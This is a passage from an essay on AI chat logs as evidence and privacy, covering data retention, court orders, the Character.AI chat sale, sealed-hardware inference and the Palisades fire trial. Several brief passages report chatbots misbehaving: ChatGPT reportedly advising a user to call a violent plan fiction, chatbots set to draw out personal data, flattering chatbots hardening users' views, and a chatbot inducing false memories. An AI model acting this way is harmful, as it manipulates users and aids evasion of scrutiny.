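The reviewers' success rates are probably too high as well, because they read the same words that the software misclassified. A real plan can look like a novelist's murder scene, especially if the planner has learned to call it fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to do. Police can check things that a reviewer can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has been sending threats, and in Florida they found the texts.

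The most useful figures would therefore be how often police find something like those texts after a referral, and how often they find nothing. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing those figures.

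## The view that the record should not be kept

People who hold this view want AI companies to give up the ability to read users' conversations, or at least to delete them quickly. OpenAI could report the Florida man because it could read what he typed. If the provider had no readable copy of Dana's Saturday question, detectives could not get it from the provider, even with a valid warrant.

Supporters of this view mainly argue that legal protection can change and usually has exceptions. Three justices dissented in *Chatrie*, attorney-client privilege doesn't cover plans for future crimes, and companies can rewrite their policies. These limits don't matter if there is no log. Some supporters want technical protection as a basis for legal protection, not as a substitute. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz sympathizes with Altman's idea of an AI privilege but thinks the case for it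 depends on "a credible technical floor", because a company's promise is not enough.

### What Google did with Location History

The best precedent is the service at issue in *Chatrie*. Google used to keep its users' Location History on its own servers, so police could ask it who had been near a crime. Google told the Supreme Court that it had objected to over 3,000 of these requests, called geofence warrants, on constitutional grounds. In December 2023 it announced a different solution, storing the data on users' phones. It also promised to cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three, according to EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Policy Update*. Users could back up the data with end-to-end encryption (9to5Google's *Google will store Location History, Maps Timeline on your device for privacy*), so Google would store the file but couldn't read it.

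The Record reports that all of this location data has been on users' devices since July 2025, and that Google can no longer answer geofence warrants. The change came almost a year before the ruling in *Chatrie* and protects users more fully than the ruling does, because police with a valid warrant can still get location data from any company that has it, and Google no longer has it.

But the change covers only one service. Google's terms warned people who turned off Location History that the company might still collect their location from searches and other apps, according to EPIC's *Bloomberg Law* (2023). Police can also search a phone, and Google could reverse the change.

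A chat log is harder to keep off a provider's computers than a list of coordinates. A phone can record its own position, but Dana's phone usually can't answer her question, so it sends the question to the provider. Encryption protects her words on the way there, but the server has to decrypt them because the model calculates its answer from the text. A messaging service, by contrast, can deliver a message without decrypting it. Mathematical techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Schneier calls them "expensive" and "esoteric" in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

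The server needs the text only while it is answering. Providers keep it afterwards for other reasons, such as showing users their history, training models and investigating abuse.

### Short retention and *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The simplest remedy is to delete conversations soon after they end. Many chatbots offer temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and are deleted by the provider after a set period, often 30 days. If Dana had used one on Saturday, detectives who arrived two months later would normally have found nothing, though they might still have obtained the chat if they had come the following week.

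A copyright lawsuit showed that a court can suspend this protection. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' output that was subject to a 30-day retention limit, according to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025). *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (MLex, 2025) explains that Wang wanted to know whether the chats users deleted contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

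OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon its privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted about their health or their marriages, even though those users had no part in the dispute.

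The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new conversations as of September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving the output of certain accounts. A temporary chat that an American user had in June 2025 could therefore still be stored long after she thought it had been deleted.

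In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had offered to search for and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang refused because other conversations could bear on OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. She thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was small compared with OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the conversations (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

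De-identification is the weakest of these safeguards. Software can remove Dana's name and phone number, but a colleague might still recognize a payroll clerk who is considering a job in a particular city and having trouble with her husband. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and Times reporters soon identified one of the searchers. But AOL had put its data on the open internet, while the lawyers in the OpenAI case may use the chats only for the lawsuit.

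Other legal duties can stop a company from deleting data. No general federal law in the United States makes AI companies keep ordinary conversations. But under the Stored Communications Act, the government can require a provider to preserve records it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. Providers that report child sexual abuse material must keep the reported content for a year. European data protection law, by contrast, mostly limits retention, letting companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, though some member states still have narrower retention rules.

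### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Keeping chats also exposes them to whoever owns the company next. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its 12 million monthly users typically spent two hours a day on it. When users asked its chatbot whether their conversations were private, it described itself as "a safe, confidential space", according to a Justice Department filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that it seemed to allow the sale of at least some chats.

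In November the company chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The $10 million contract required a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract would lapse once the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

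Forty-two attorneys general objected to a planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale would cover chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

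Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to a data buyer and says the chats are moving so people can keep using their accounts and histories. It says the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the judge could still reject the sale or add conditions.

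The company's explanation is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But a company they did not confide in will now decide how to answer a subpoena for what they said. Deleting old chats by default would have left far less to transfer.

### Running the model at home

The most complete way to keep a log from a provider is to run the AI system on the user's own device. Dana would download a model, and her own processor would generate the replies. The provider would have nothing to disclose, preserve or sell. Google does this for some features on its Pixel phones with a small model, Gemini Nano, and Apple does it for simpler requests on its devices. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the privacy advocate dkg argues that anyone who wants AI in private chats should start with local computing instead of a network service.

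The main drawback is lower quality. Gemini Nano "can't compete" with models that run on large servers, according to *Google says new cloud-based “Private AI Compute” is just as secure*. A small model could probably tidy up Dana's letter to her landlord, but she might want a stronger one to tell her whether the lease lets him keep the deposit.

Another option is to answer questions on a server but encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user has. *Lumo*, an AI assistant from the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, works this way. Proton says it keeps no logs of questions or replies and that only the user's device can decrypt saved conversations. A warrant for Dana's old chats would then produce a file that neither Proton nor the police could read. But the server still handles each new question in readable form, so she has to trust Proton not to copy it. Proton publishes the code,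 but this helps only if the server runs that same code, which users of most cloud services can't check.

### Sealed hardware

Some companies now try to solve this problem with a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that is designed to keep data hidden even from the people who run the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the most fully documented system of this kind. If Dana's iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, the following happens:

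1. Apple's servers identify the software they are running with a cryptographic fingerprint. Her phone compares this with a public log and refuses to send anything to a server whose software is not listed.
2. The phone encrypts her question so that only a few of the approved servers can decrypt it. The machines that route it through the data center can't read it.
3. An outside company relays the request and hides her internet address. A single-use token shows that she may use the service without showing who she is.
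4. The server decrypts the question, answers it and deletes both. It has no general logging tool and no way for Apple's engineers to log in remotely.

Under this design, Apple would have nothing to give detectives who asked for the conversation later. It would also struggle to intercept Dana's future questions, because its machines route requests without identifying the sender. If a government ordered Apple to add a recording function, Apple would have to list the altered software in the public log before phones would use it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software listed in a log entry, so outside researchers might not discover the change immediately.

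Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that in 2026 the company began extending the system to Google's data centers and Nvidia chips, with some protections phased in over the summer. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for its Gemini models. Google publishes fingerprints of the software and has commissioned an outside audit. But in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the evidence that its servers run the approved programs, so users had to trust Google more than they had to trust Apple.

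Meta brought the idea to a much larger audience in May 2026 with Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI assistant on WhatsApp. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta keeps no record on its servers and says it can't read the messages. In October, the browser company Brave added sealed processing for one of the models in its assistant, Leo (Sudhanshu K, 2026, *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*).

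An analysis from the Cross-Border Data Forum calls Meta's protection "architectural rather than contractual". That improves on a privacy policy, but architecture can have faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that undermined the promised privacy. Meta fixed them before launch. Researchers with physical access to a server have also defeated sealed hardware from major chip makers, and the company that owns the data center always has that access. EFF technologists Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) doubt that sealed servers solve the problem and are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*).

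These doubts matter more for a spy agency's target than for Dana. A local detective investigating overtime fraud is unlikely to get a company to attack its own chips. In an ordinary investigation, a sealed system that keeps no record probably protects privacy almost as well as a local model, and it gives better answers.

### What people would lose

Many users want their AI system to remember them. If the provider didn't keep Monday's conversation, Dana would have to upload her lease again whenever her landlord wrote back. Encrypted storage can solve much of this, because her phone could keep the history and send the relevant parts with each new question. WhatsApp may let people keep some Incognito chats within the sealed system, its head has said, according to *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*.

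But if police get into Dana's phone, they can read any history that she can open. With local storage, police would have to seek the history from her phone instead of from the provider, and American courts disagree about whether she must unlock it. She would at least know that police had asked for access, and she might have a Fifth Amendment objection. Incognito Chat avoids the problem by deleting conversations from the phone when the user leaves the session, but then Dana has no history either.

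The more serious drawback is lost evidence. The FBI used Google's location data to identify suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol (emptywheel, *Google Kills the Geofence Capability*), and police have also used geofence warrants in cold cases (Putman, *Google announces it will revoke access to location history*). Google also supplied Chatrie's name. If no provider had data to hand over, some crimes would go unsolved.

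Law enforcement officials have long made this complaint about encrypted phones and messages. In 2019 the US Attorney General, William Barr, criticized "warrant-proof" encryption, and in 2024 European police chiefs urged governments and companies to preserve access to messages. The argument applies equally to sealed AI conversations. It is still unclear how far American courts can force a company to redesign a product for investigators. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

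Supporters of deletion can reply that police managed without chat logs until a few years ago. Police would still have phones, witnesses and bank records, and in Dana's case the timesheets. This is a good answer for overtime fraud but a less convincing one for a murder in which the only evidence of planning was a conversation. It also doesn't address the case of an innocent person whom someone else's log would have cleared.

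A provider that can't read conversations can't notice when a user is planning to kill someone. A system sealed inside protected hardware could still refuse to help, because its safety checks can run there too. But it would have to send out part of the conversation to warn anyone, so a company whose staff report dangerous chats can't also promise that nobody will ever read one. Users would also have to trust whoever decides what the system sends.

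Not keeping records can protect a company as well as its users. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge need the shooter's conversations to show how ChatGPT responded to her. If OpenAI had never kept them, and she had deleted her own copies, the families would have much less evidence.

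## Does an AI conversation show what a person thinks?

All six positions assume that a chat log reveals something about the person who typed it. Accurate logs are valuable evidence, and reading them is a serious intrusion. If logs often mislead, an investigator may intrude just as much and also reach the wrong conclusion. The research suggests that people are fairly candid with machines about facts such as an illness or a failed course, but it gives much less reason to trust logs about what people believe or intend.

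### Are people more candid with machines?

The classic experiment appears in "It's only a computer" (2014), by the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues. Participants had a health-screening interview with an animated character on a screen. The researchers told some that software controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to software reported being less afraid of disclosing things and trying less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

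People who talk willingly may still be inaccurate, and researchers can measure accuracy only if they already know the truth. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed University of Maryland graduates about matters in the university's records, such as failing grades. Graduates who filled in a web form admitted more embarrassing facts than those who spoke to an interviewer by phone, and their answers matched the records better. This result may not apply to conversations with AI systems, which, unlike a web form, can respond sympathetically and ask follow-up questions.

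The amount of private material in a chatbot log depends on how the chatbot behaved as well as on how open the user is. In a 2025 experiment with 502 people, Xiao Zhan and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with versions they had instructed to draw out personal information. The instructed versions got considerably more. The most effective approach was to offer sympathy and seem to share something in return, which users also found less risky than direct questions.

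### What a single conversation gives away

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a reader could learn about someone from one conversation. They simulated the conversations to avoid exposing real people. They drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey, split equally among people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude played each person and was told to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses about each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation and history of counseling.

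On average, the model found evidence about nine of the 21 attributes. When it made a guess, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three answers was right 94.3% of the time. It recovered 33% of the average profile counting only first guesses, and 41% counting all three. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and 45% revealed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and the most distressed users were no more exposed than the others.

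Real counseling transcripts revealed almost the same number of attributes as the simulated conversations, but in a different mix. The simulated conversations revealed how depressed the person was in 86% of cases, compared with 27% for the real ones. They revealed the person's sex in 25% of cases, compared with 86% for the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their ordinary circumstances. The three-guess figure is also somewhat inflated, because one attribute has only three possible values.

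Even without these problems, the study would not show that a log reveals what someone thinks. The model's first guess was right 95% of the time about whether a person had a mental health condition, but only 40% of the time about how often the person got emotional support. It also made errors on factual attributes, getting the person's occupation wrong in about a third of cases. None of the attributes in the study was a belief or a plan, which is usually what a prosecutor wants to prove.

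### Words that don't express the user's view

When talking to AI systems, people type many things they don't believe. A student preparing for a debate asks for the best case for a policy she hates. A novelist asks how quickly a poison works. A father types his son's question about a knife the police have taken. Dana might ask about divorce for her sister and write "my husband" because it is quicker than explaining.

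A friend who was asked worrying questions would probably ask why, and the answer would explain them. An AI system can often answer without knowing the reason, so the log may not include it. Any reason the user gives may be false, so someone reading the log can't safely infer innocence from a claim to be writing a novel, or bad intent from the lack of such an explanation.

Even a sincere dark thought is weak evidence of a plan. In a 1993 survey of American students by Kenrick and Sheets, 73% of the men and 66% of the women recalled at least one fantasy about killing someone, and hardly any of them can have gone on to kill. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have violent thoughts that horrify them, and many repeatedly seek reassurance. A man with the disorder could ask a chatbot every night whether he is likely to hurt his child, and an investigator might mistake his terror of violence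 for an interest in it.

Logs are also selective, because people mostly write about what they need help with. On Wednesday, Dana listed what was wrong with her marriage, since those problems made the job in another city tempting. She had no reason to list what was right with it. A stranger who read only the log could easily conclude that she meant to leave her husband.

### Words that the system supplied

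An AI system can also change what users write and what they think afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side in their posts and to favor it in a later survey. A prosecutor who quoted one of their posts would be quoting views that came partly from the software.

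Conversation can be more persuasive than a written argument. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that chatting with an AI system about a political issue shifted opinions substantially more than reading a short message from the same system. But the researchers had told the systems to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not supposed to do.

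Ordinary chatbots more often err by agreeing too much. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. If Dana's system had told her that anyone would have approved the overtime claim, she might have ended up typing that she had done nothing wrong. Her employer's lawyer could present this as a lack of remorse, even though she had started the conversation by asking whether she should feel remorse.

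This can happen with facts too, though less easily than with opinions. Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had some of them answer misleading questions from a chatbot that praised wrong answers. Those people formed about three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned. Few chatbots do this, and one is unlikely to have persuaded Dana that she had approved a claim when she hadn't. But a system that asked, "So you knew from the start?" could lead her to agree that she had known something she only began to suspect later.

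The system's memory notes call for even more caution, because a note such as "user feels guilty about work" is the software's summary of Dana, and she may never have read it.

### The Palisades fire

Shortly after midnight on January 1, 2025, a brush fire started near a hiking trail in the hills above Los Angeles. Investigators believe it smoldered underground for a week until strong winds turned it into the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures. Federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver who had been at the trail that night, with starting the brush fire.

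Around the time of his 911 calls, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether you are "at fault if a fire is lift [sic] because of your cigarettes", and it answered yes, according to Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025).

Prosecutors believed he had lit the fire on purpose, probably with a lighter, and had asked about cigarettes to create a more "innocent explanation", KRDO reports, though the question looks like the start of a confession to an accident. The criminal complaint cites the question and the 911 calls as signs that he "wanted to preserve evidence" of himself trying to help (Fortune, 2025).

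Several other readings fit the same words. He may have dropped a cigarette and panicked. He may have had nothing to do with the fire but feared that people would blame him because he was there. Or he may have been wondering about smokers in general, since "you" often means anyone. The typing error suggests haste, but he would have been just as likely to hurry whether or not he was guilty.

Prosecutors treated Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes as staged, but they treated his complaints to ChatGPT as sincere. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that prosecutors drew on more than 8,000 interactions to show his state of mind. It also reports that Michael Montevidoni, the lead agent, testified that Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT as a "diary". Both readings could be right, because a person can be candid for months and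 then lie once when he expects trouble. But the log doesn't show which entries are honest, so the government needed other evidence to support its reading, such as the location data from his phone and the video he took in his car, which showed a lighter in the glove compartment.

Rinderknecht's complaints concerned inequality, climate change and his own unhappiness. "Why am I so angry all the time?" he asked. Prosecutors argued that he had wanted revenge on society. Montevidoni also described prompts from the summer of 2025 in which Rinderknecht asked for the home address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill him. The threat is weak evidence of what he intended on January 1, because he typed it about six months after the fire.

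The first trial in the Palisades fire arson case ended in June 2026 with the jury deadlocked 10 to 2 in favor of acquittal. One of the ten said she talked to ChatGPT all the time and was angry that prosecutors were "putting his character down for just being human" (Futterman, 2026, *Palisades fire arson case ends in mistrial*). She also thought there was "just not enough proof" (Claims Journal, 2026), so the chats may not have decided her vote.

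A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht on November 20 (LAist, *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, 2026). Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, 2026). The verdict supports the claim that he started the fire, but it doesn't settle what he meant by the question about cigarettes. Most of the first jury wanted to acquit even after hearing months of his private complaints. Hearing him answer questions in person seems to have mattered most to the second jury.

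### When a log is strong evidence

Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student whom police suspected of damaging 17 parked cars, left a much clearer record. Malkin reports that he typed "I was smashing the windshields of random fs cars" and added that he had got away with it the year before. He was describing something he had already done, in enough detail for police to compare it with the damaged cars. He also had a reason to be accurate, because he was asking whether police could identify him and a false account would have got him a useless answer.

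A question on its own is usually weaker evidence of what a person thinks. According to TechRadar, investigators say a murder suspect's chats included a question about what happens to a person "in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster". Someone who watches crime dramas could ask the same thing. The question becomes incriminating only when combined with other facts, such as that the suspect asked it just before a body was found in a garbage bag.

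By this standard, Dana's Saturday message would be good evidence. She named the claim, said what she had known when she approved it, and gave the amount, all of which an investigator could compare with the timesheets. Her Wednesday message would be poor evidence of whether she meant to leave her husband, because she was still deciding. A reader is therefore most likely to misunderstand the part of her log that most resembles thinking.

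### How courts handle the risk

American judges don't require proof that an AI chat log reflects its writer's real thoughts before they let a jury see it. The log only has to be relevant, meaning it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Almost any prompt about fire passes this test in an arson trial, and the jury decides what the prompt means.

The main safeguard is Rule 403, but a judge can exclude evidence under it only if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Prosecutors also can't use a defendant's past acts just to show bad character, though they can use them to show motive or intent.

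Judge Anne Hwang had to apply these rules to Rinderknecht's chats. She refused to suppress the evidence investigators had found under their search warrants, according to Law360's *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*. But she barred prosecutors from showing jurors AI-generated images of a burning city that he had made months before the fire, according to the Associated Press' *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused*. The defense had called the images prejudicial and taken out of context. The images also raise a problem that a diary doesn't, because ChatGPT generated the details of the flames and the fleeing crowds.

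Jurors still heard that he had repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames and floods and had cursed at ChatGPT when it objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). Hwang told them to treat his ChatGPT records as evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not as evidence that he had set the fire. That instruction is hard to follow, because someone who accepts that a man wanted revenge on society will find it more likely that he lit a fire.

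Hwang also excluded evidence that Rinderknecht had burned a Bible, which he had described to ChatGPT, and had threatened to burn down his sister's house. His lawyer, Steve Haney, then asked Montevidoni whether he had ever found searches about arson or how to start a fire, and the agent repeatedly answered no. A man who told ChatGPT so much might have mentioned a plan to start a fire, so this is probably the clearest public example of digital records helping a defendant. But removing unfair material from a log can make the rest of it misleading, and Hwang worried that jurors would now wrongly think Rinderknecht had never deliberately burned anything. Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible* reports that she forbade Haney to argue in closing that his client had no such history.

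Federal courts also have a rule of completeness. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the jury to hear, at the same time, any other part that in fairness belongs with it. If a prosecutor quoted Dana as typing "I knew he had padded the hours", her lawyer could insist on including the question that followed. The rule works well within a single conversation, but how it applies is less clear when the explanation is in a different chat three weeks earlier, or when a log has thousands of entries and each side can find some that support its case.

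Completeness matters more for defendants than for prosecutors because of the hearsay rules. Prosecutors can generally use a defendant's earlier statements against him, but he usually can't introduce his own earlier statements to prove that they were true. An exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time might cover a message in which Dana wrote that she meant to reject the next padded claim, but it wouldn't normally cover one in which she recalled being deceived about the first.

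Finally, the side that offers a log has to show **who typed it**. It needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that the defendant did. Account records, possession of the phone or details that few others knew will often be enough. Courts have sometimes asked for more. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had linked a threatening MySpace page to the defendant's girlfriend mainly through her photograph, birth date and similar details, which someone else could have posted. It can also be hard to tell who typed a message when couples or families share a chatbot subscription. Even when the typist is known, some of the words may be someone else's, because the log may show a pasted email from Dana's colleague as part of her own message.

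Research on rap lyrics suggests why judges should worry about prejudice, though it is only an analogy. Fischoff (1999) described a young man to 134 students and showed some of them violent lyrics he had written. The lyrics hurt their opinion of him more than learning that he was on trial for murder did. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016) found that people took the same violent lyrics more literally when they believed the lyrics came from a rap song rather than a country song. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Skinner* (2014) that prosecutors should not have read a defendant's lyrics to the jury because the lyrics had no strong connection to the shooting.

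Rappers perform for an audience and often play a character, whereas most people who type to a chatbot expect no audience. Jurors may therefore be right to take a chat more literally than a song. But if they assume that everything typed in private is sincere, they will misread a novelist drafting a scene or a man terrified of hurting his child.

### What study would settle it

Researchers would need to compare chat logs with intentions they know about from another source. Crimes are too rare for this, but researchers could start with ordinary decisions. Some long-running surveys ask the same people every year whether they plan to move, change jobs or separate from a partner, and later record whether they did. Researchers could ask these people to donate their past chats. The participants would have written them without knowing that anyone would study them, which avoids the main weakness of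 experiments in which people know that researchers are watching.

Detectives, mock jurors and AI models would then read the logs and judge what each person intended on a given date. Other readers would judge the same people from their emails or search histories, to test whether chat logs are more revealing than evidence that courts already accept. The most important result would be how often readers were confident but wrong, especially about people who were writing fiction or asking on a friend's behalf.

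The survey answers would be imperfect too, since people also mislead interviewers and themselves, and results about job changes might not apply to arson. But if experienced readers often couldn't tell from a year of chats whether someone planned to leave a job, judges would have good reason to demand outside evidence before letting a prosecutor use a log to prove intent.

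## Do people hold back when their conversations can be read?

Chat logs don't show what people were afraid to type. Much of the case for strong privacy protection, including Neil Richards's argument for intellectual privacy, depends on how much people leave unsaid for fear that others will read it.

There is little evidence on whether AI users hold back. It suggests that many do not hold back much, and that those who do are often worried about someone other than the police. There is more evidence from before chatbots, but researchers still disagree about what it means.

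### After the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the US government was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Millions of people learned this at about the same time, so researchers could compare online behavior before and after.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. He chose 48 articles on topics from a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June 2013 measures the immediate effect, and the change in slope measures any lasting effect.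 He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its traffic. Views of the remaining articles immediately fell by just under 25%. Their monthly total had been rising by about 41,000 views each month before the disclosures, and it fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards.

Wikipedia's overall traffic fell by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that surveillance could account for. Traffic to articles about security agencies and infrastructure, which readers had less reason to be nervous about opening, showed no statistically significant fall.

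The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest traffic before May 2013. Without the Hamas article, total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, so readers may simply have been losing interest in terrorism. Penney's method also assumed that the break in the traffic trend came in June. When Salzberg moved the break to May, the method appeared to confirm that date as well.

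In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that Salzberg had relied on articles such as "Pakistan" and "Iran", which few people would hesitate to open. Views of the 23 articles that survey participants had rated most sensitive, including "car bomb", rose until June and then fell. His reply is fair about individual articles, since one busy month in 2012 doesn't rule out a chilling effect in 2013. It is less convincing about the Boston bombing, because people look up "car bomb" after a bombing.

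The claim of a lasting effect is weaker. Salzberg added data up to 2018 and found that views had recovered by 2015, though his later figures cover all devices and may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. A temporary fall in the summer of 2013 is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Alex Marthews, who ran a digital-rights group, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, compared the popularity of 282 Google search terms in 11 countries before and after the Snowden disclosures, according to the abstract of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* on The Living Library. Nearly 6,000 people rated how much trouble or embarrassment the terms might cause. Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points, Vice reports. But other categories of search fell by a similar amount, according to the statistics blog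 StatsChat (2014), which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. Americans also kept searching for personal subjects such as "gender reassignment" as often as before, although users abroad did not, according to Priceonomics.

Most people seem to have stopped thinking about surveillance fairly quickly. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, a study of American web use, tracked Bing searches, browsing and the use of privacy tools for 30 weeks. Interest in privacy rose briefly, then fell to its old level or lower. Tor, a network that hides users' location and browsing, gained at most 15,000 American users. The study didn't measure whether people avoided particular topics, but those who had lost interest in the NSA by August probably didn't avoid encyclopedia articles because of it over the next year.

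Later work has paid more attention to how people hold back. In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants about NSA monitoring and then showed them a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made some participants less willing to comment when they thought most people disagreed with them. Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, argues that besides avoiding punishment, people who may be watched conform to what they think others expect, especially when the rules are unclear. If he is right, counting page views misses part of the effect. Dana, for example, might still ask about her marriage but describe it the way a good wife is supposed to.

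### What chatbot users believe

A Wikipedia reader can skip an article and lose little, but someone who brings a problem to a chatbot may have nowhere else to take it. The older percentages are therefore a poor guide to AI conversations. Most of the newer studies are based on a small number of interviews, which are better evidence of how people reason than of how many reason that way.

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it. Seven participants believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their chats. HIPAA, a US law, binds healthcare providers and their business partners but doesn't cover most chatbot companies.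 One woman assumed that by accepting the terms, she had agreed to something like a therapist's confidentiality form. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of what happened to their data.

Many participants did fear exposure. Thirteen worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders seeing their chats, and five worried about hackers.

Whether people think about the law seems to depend on what they are asking. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them from states that ban abortion. Most would share intimate details to get a useful answer. Abortion was the main exception, and the harms they feared from a leak included prosecution. Politics can have the same effect. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026)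 quotes a user who was afraid of "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". Dana's question was about her conscience, so she may not have realized that she was creating evidence.

### What they do about it

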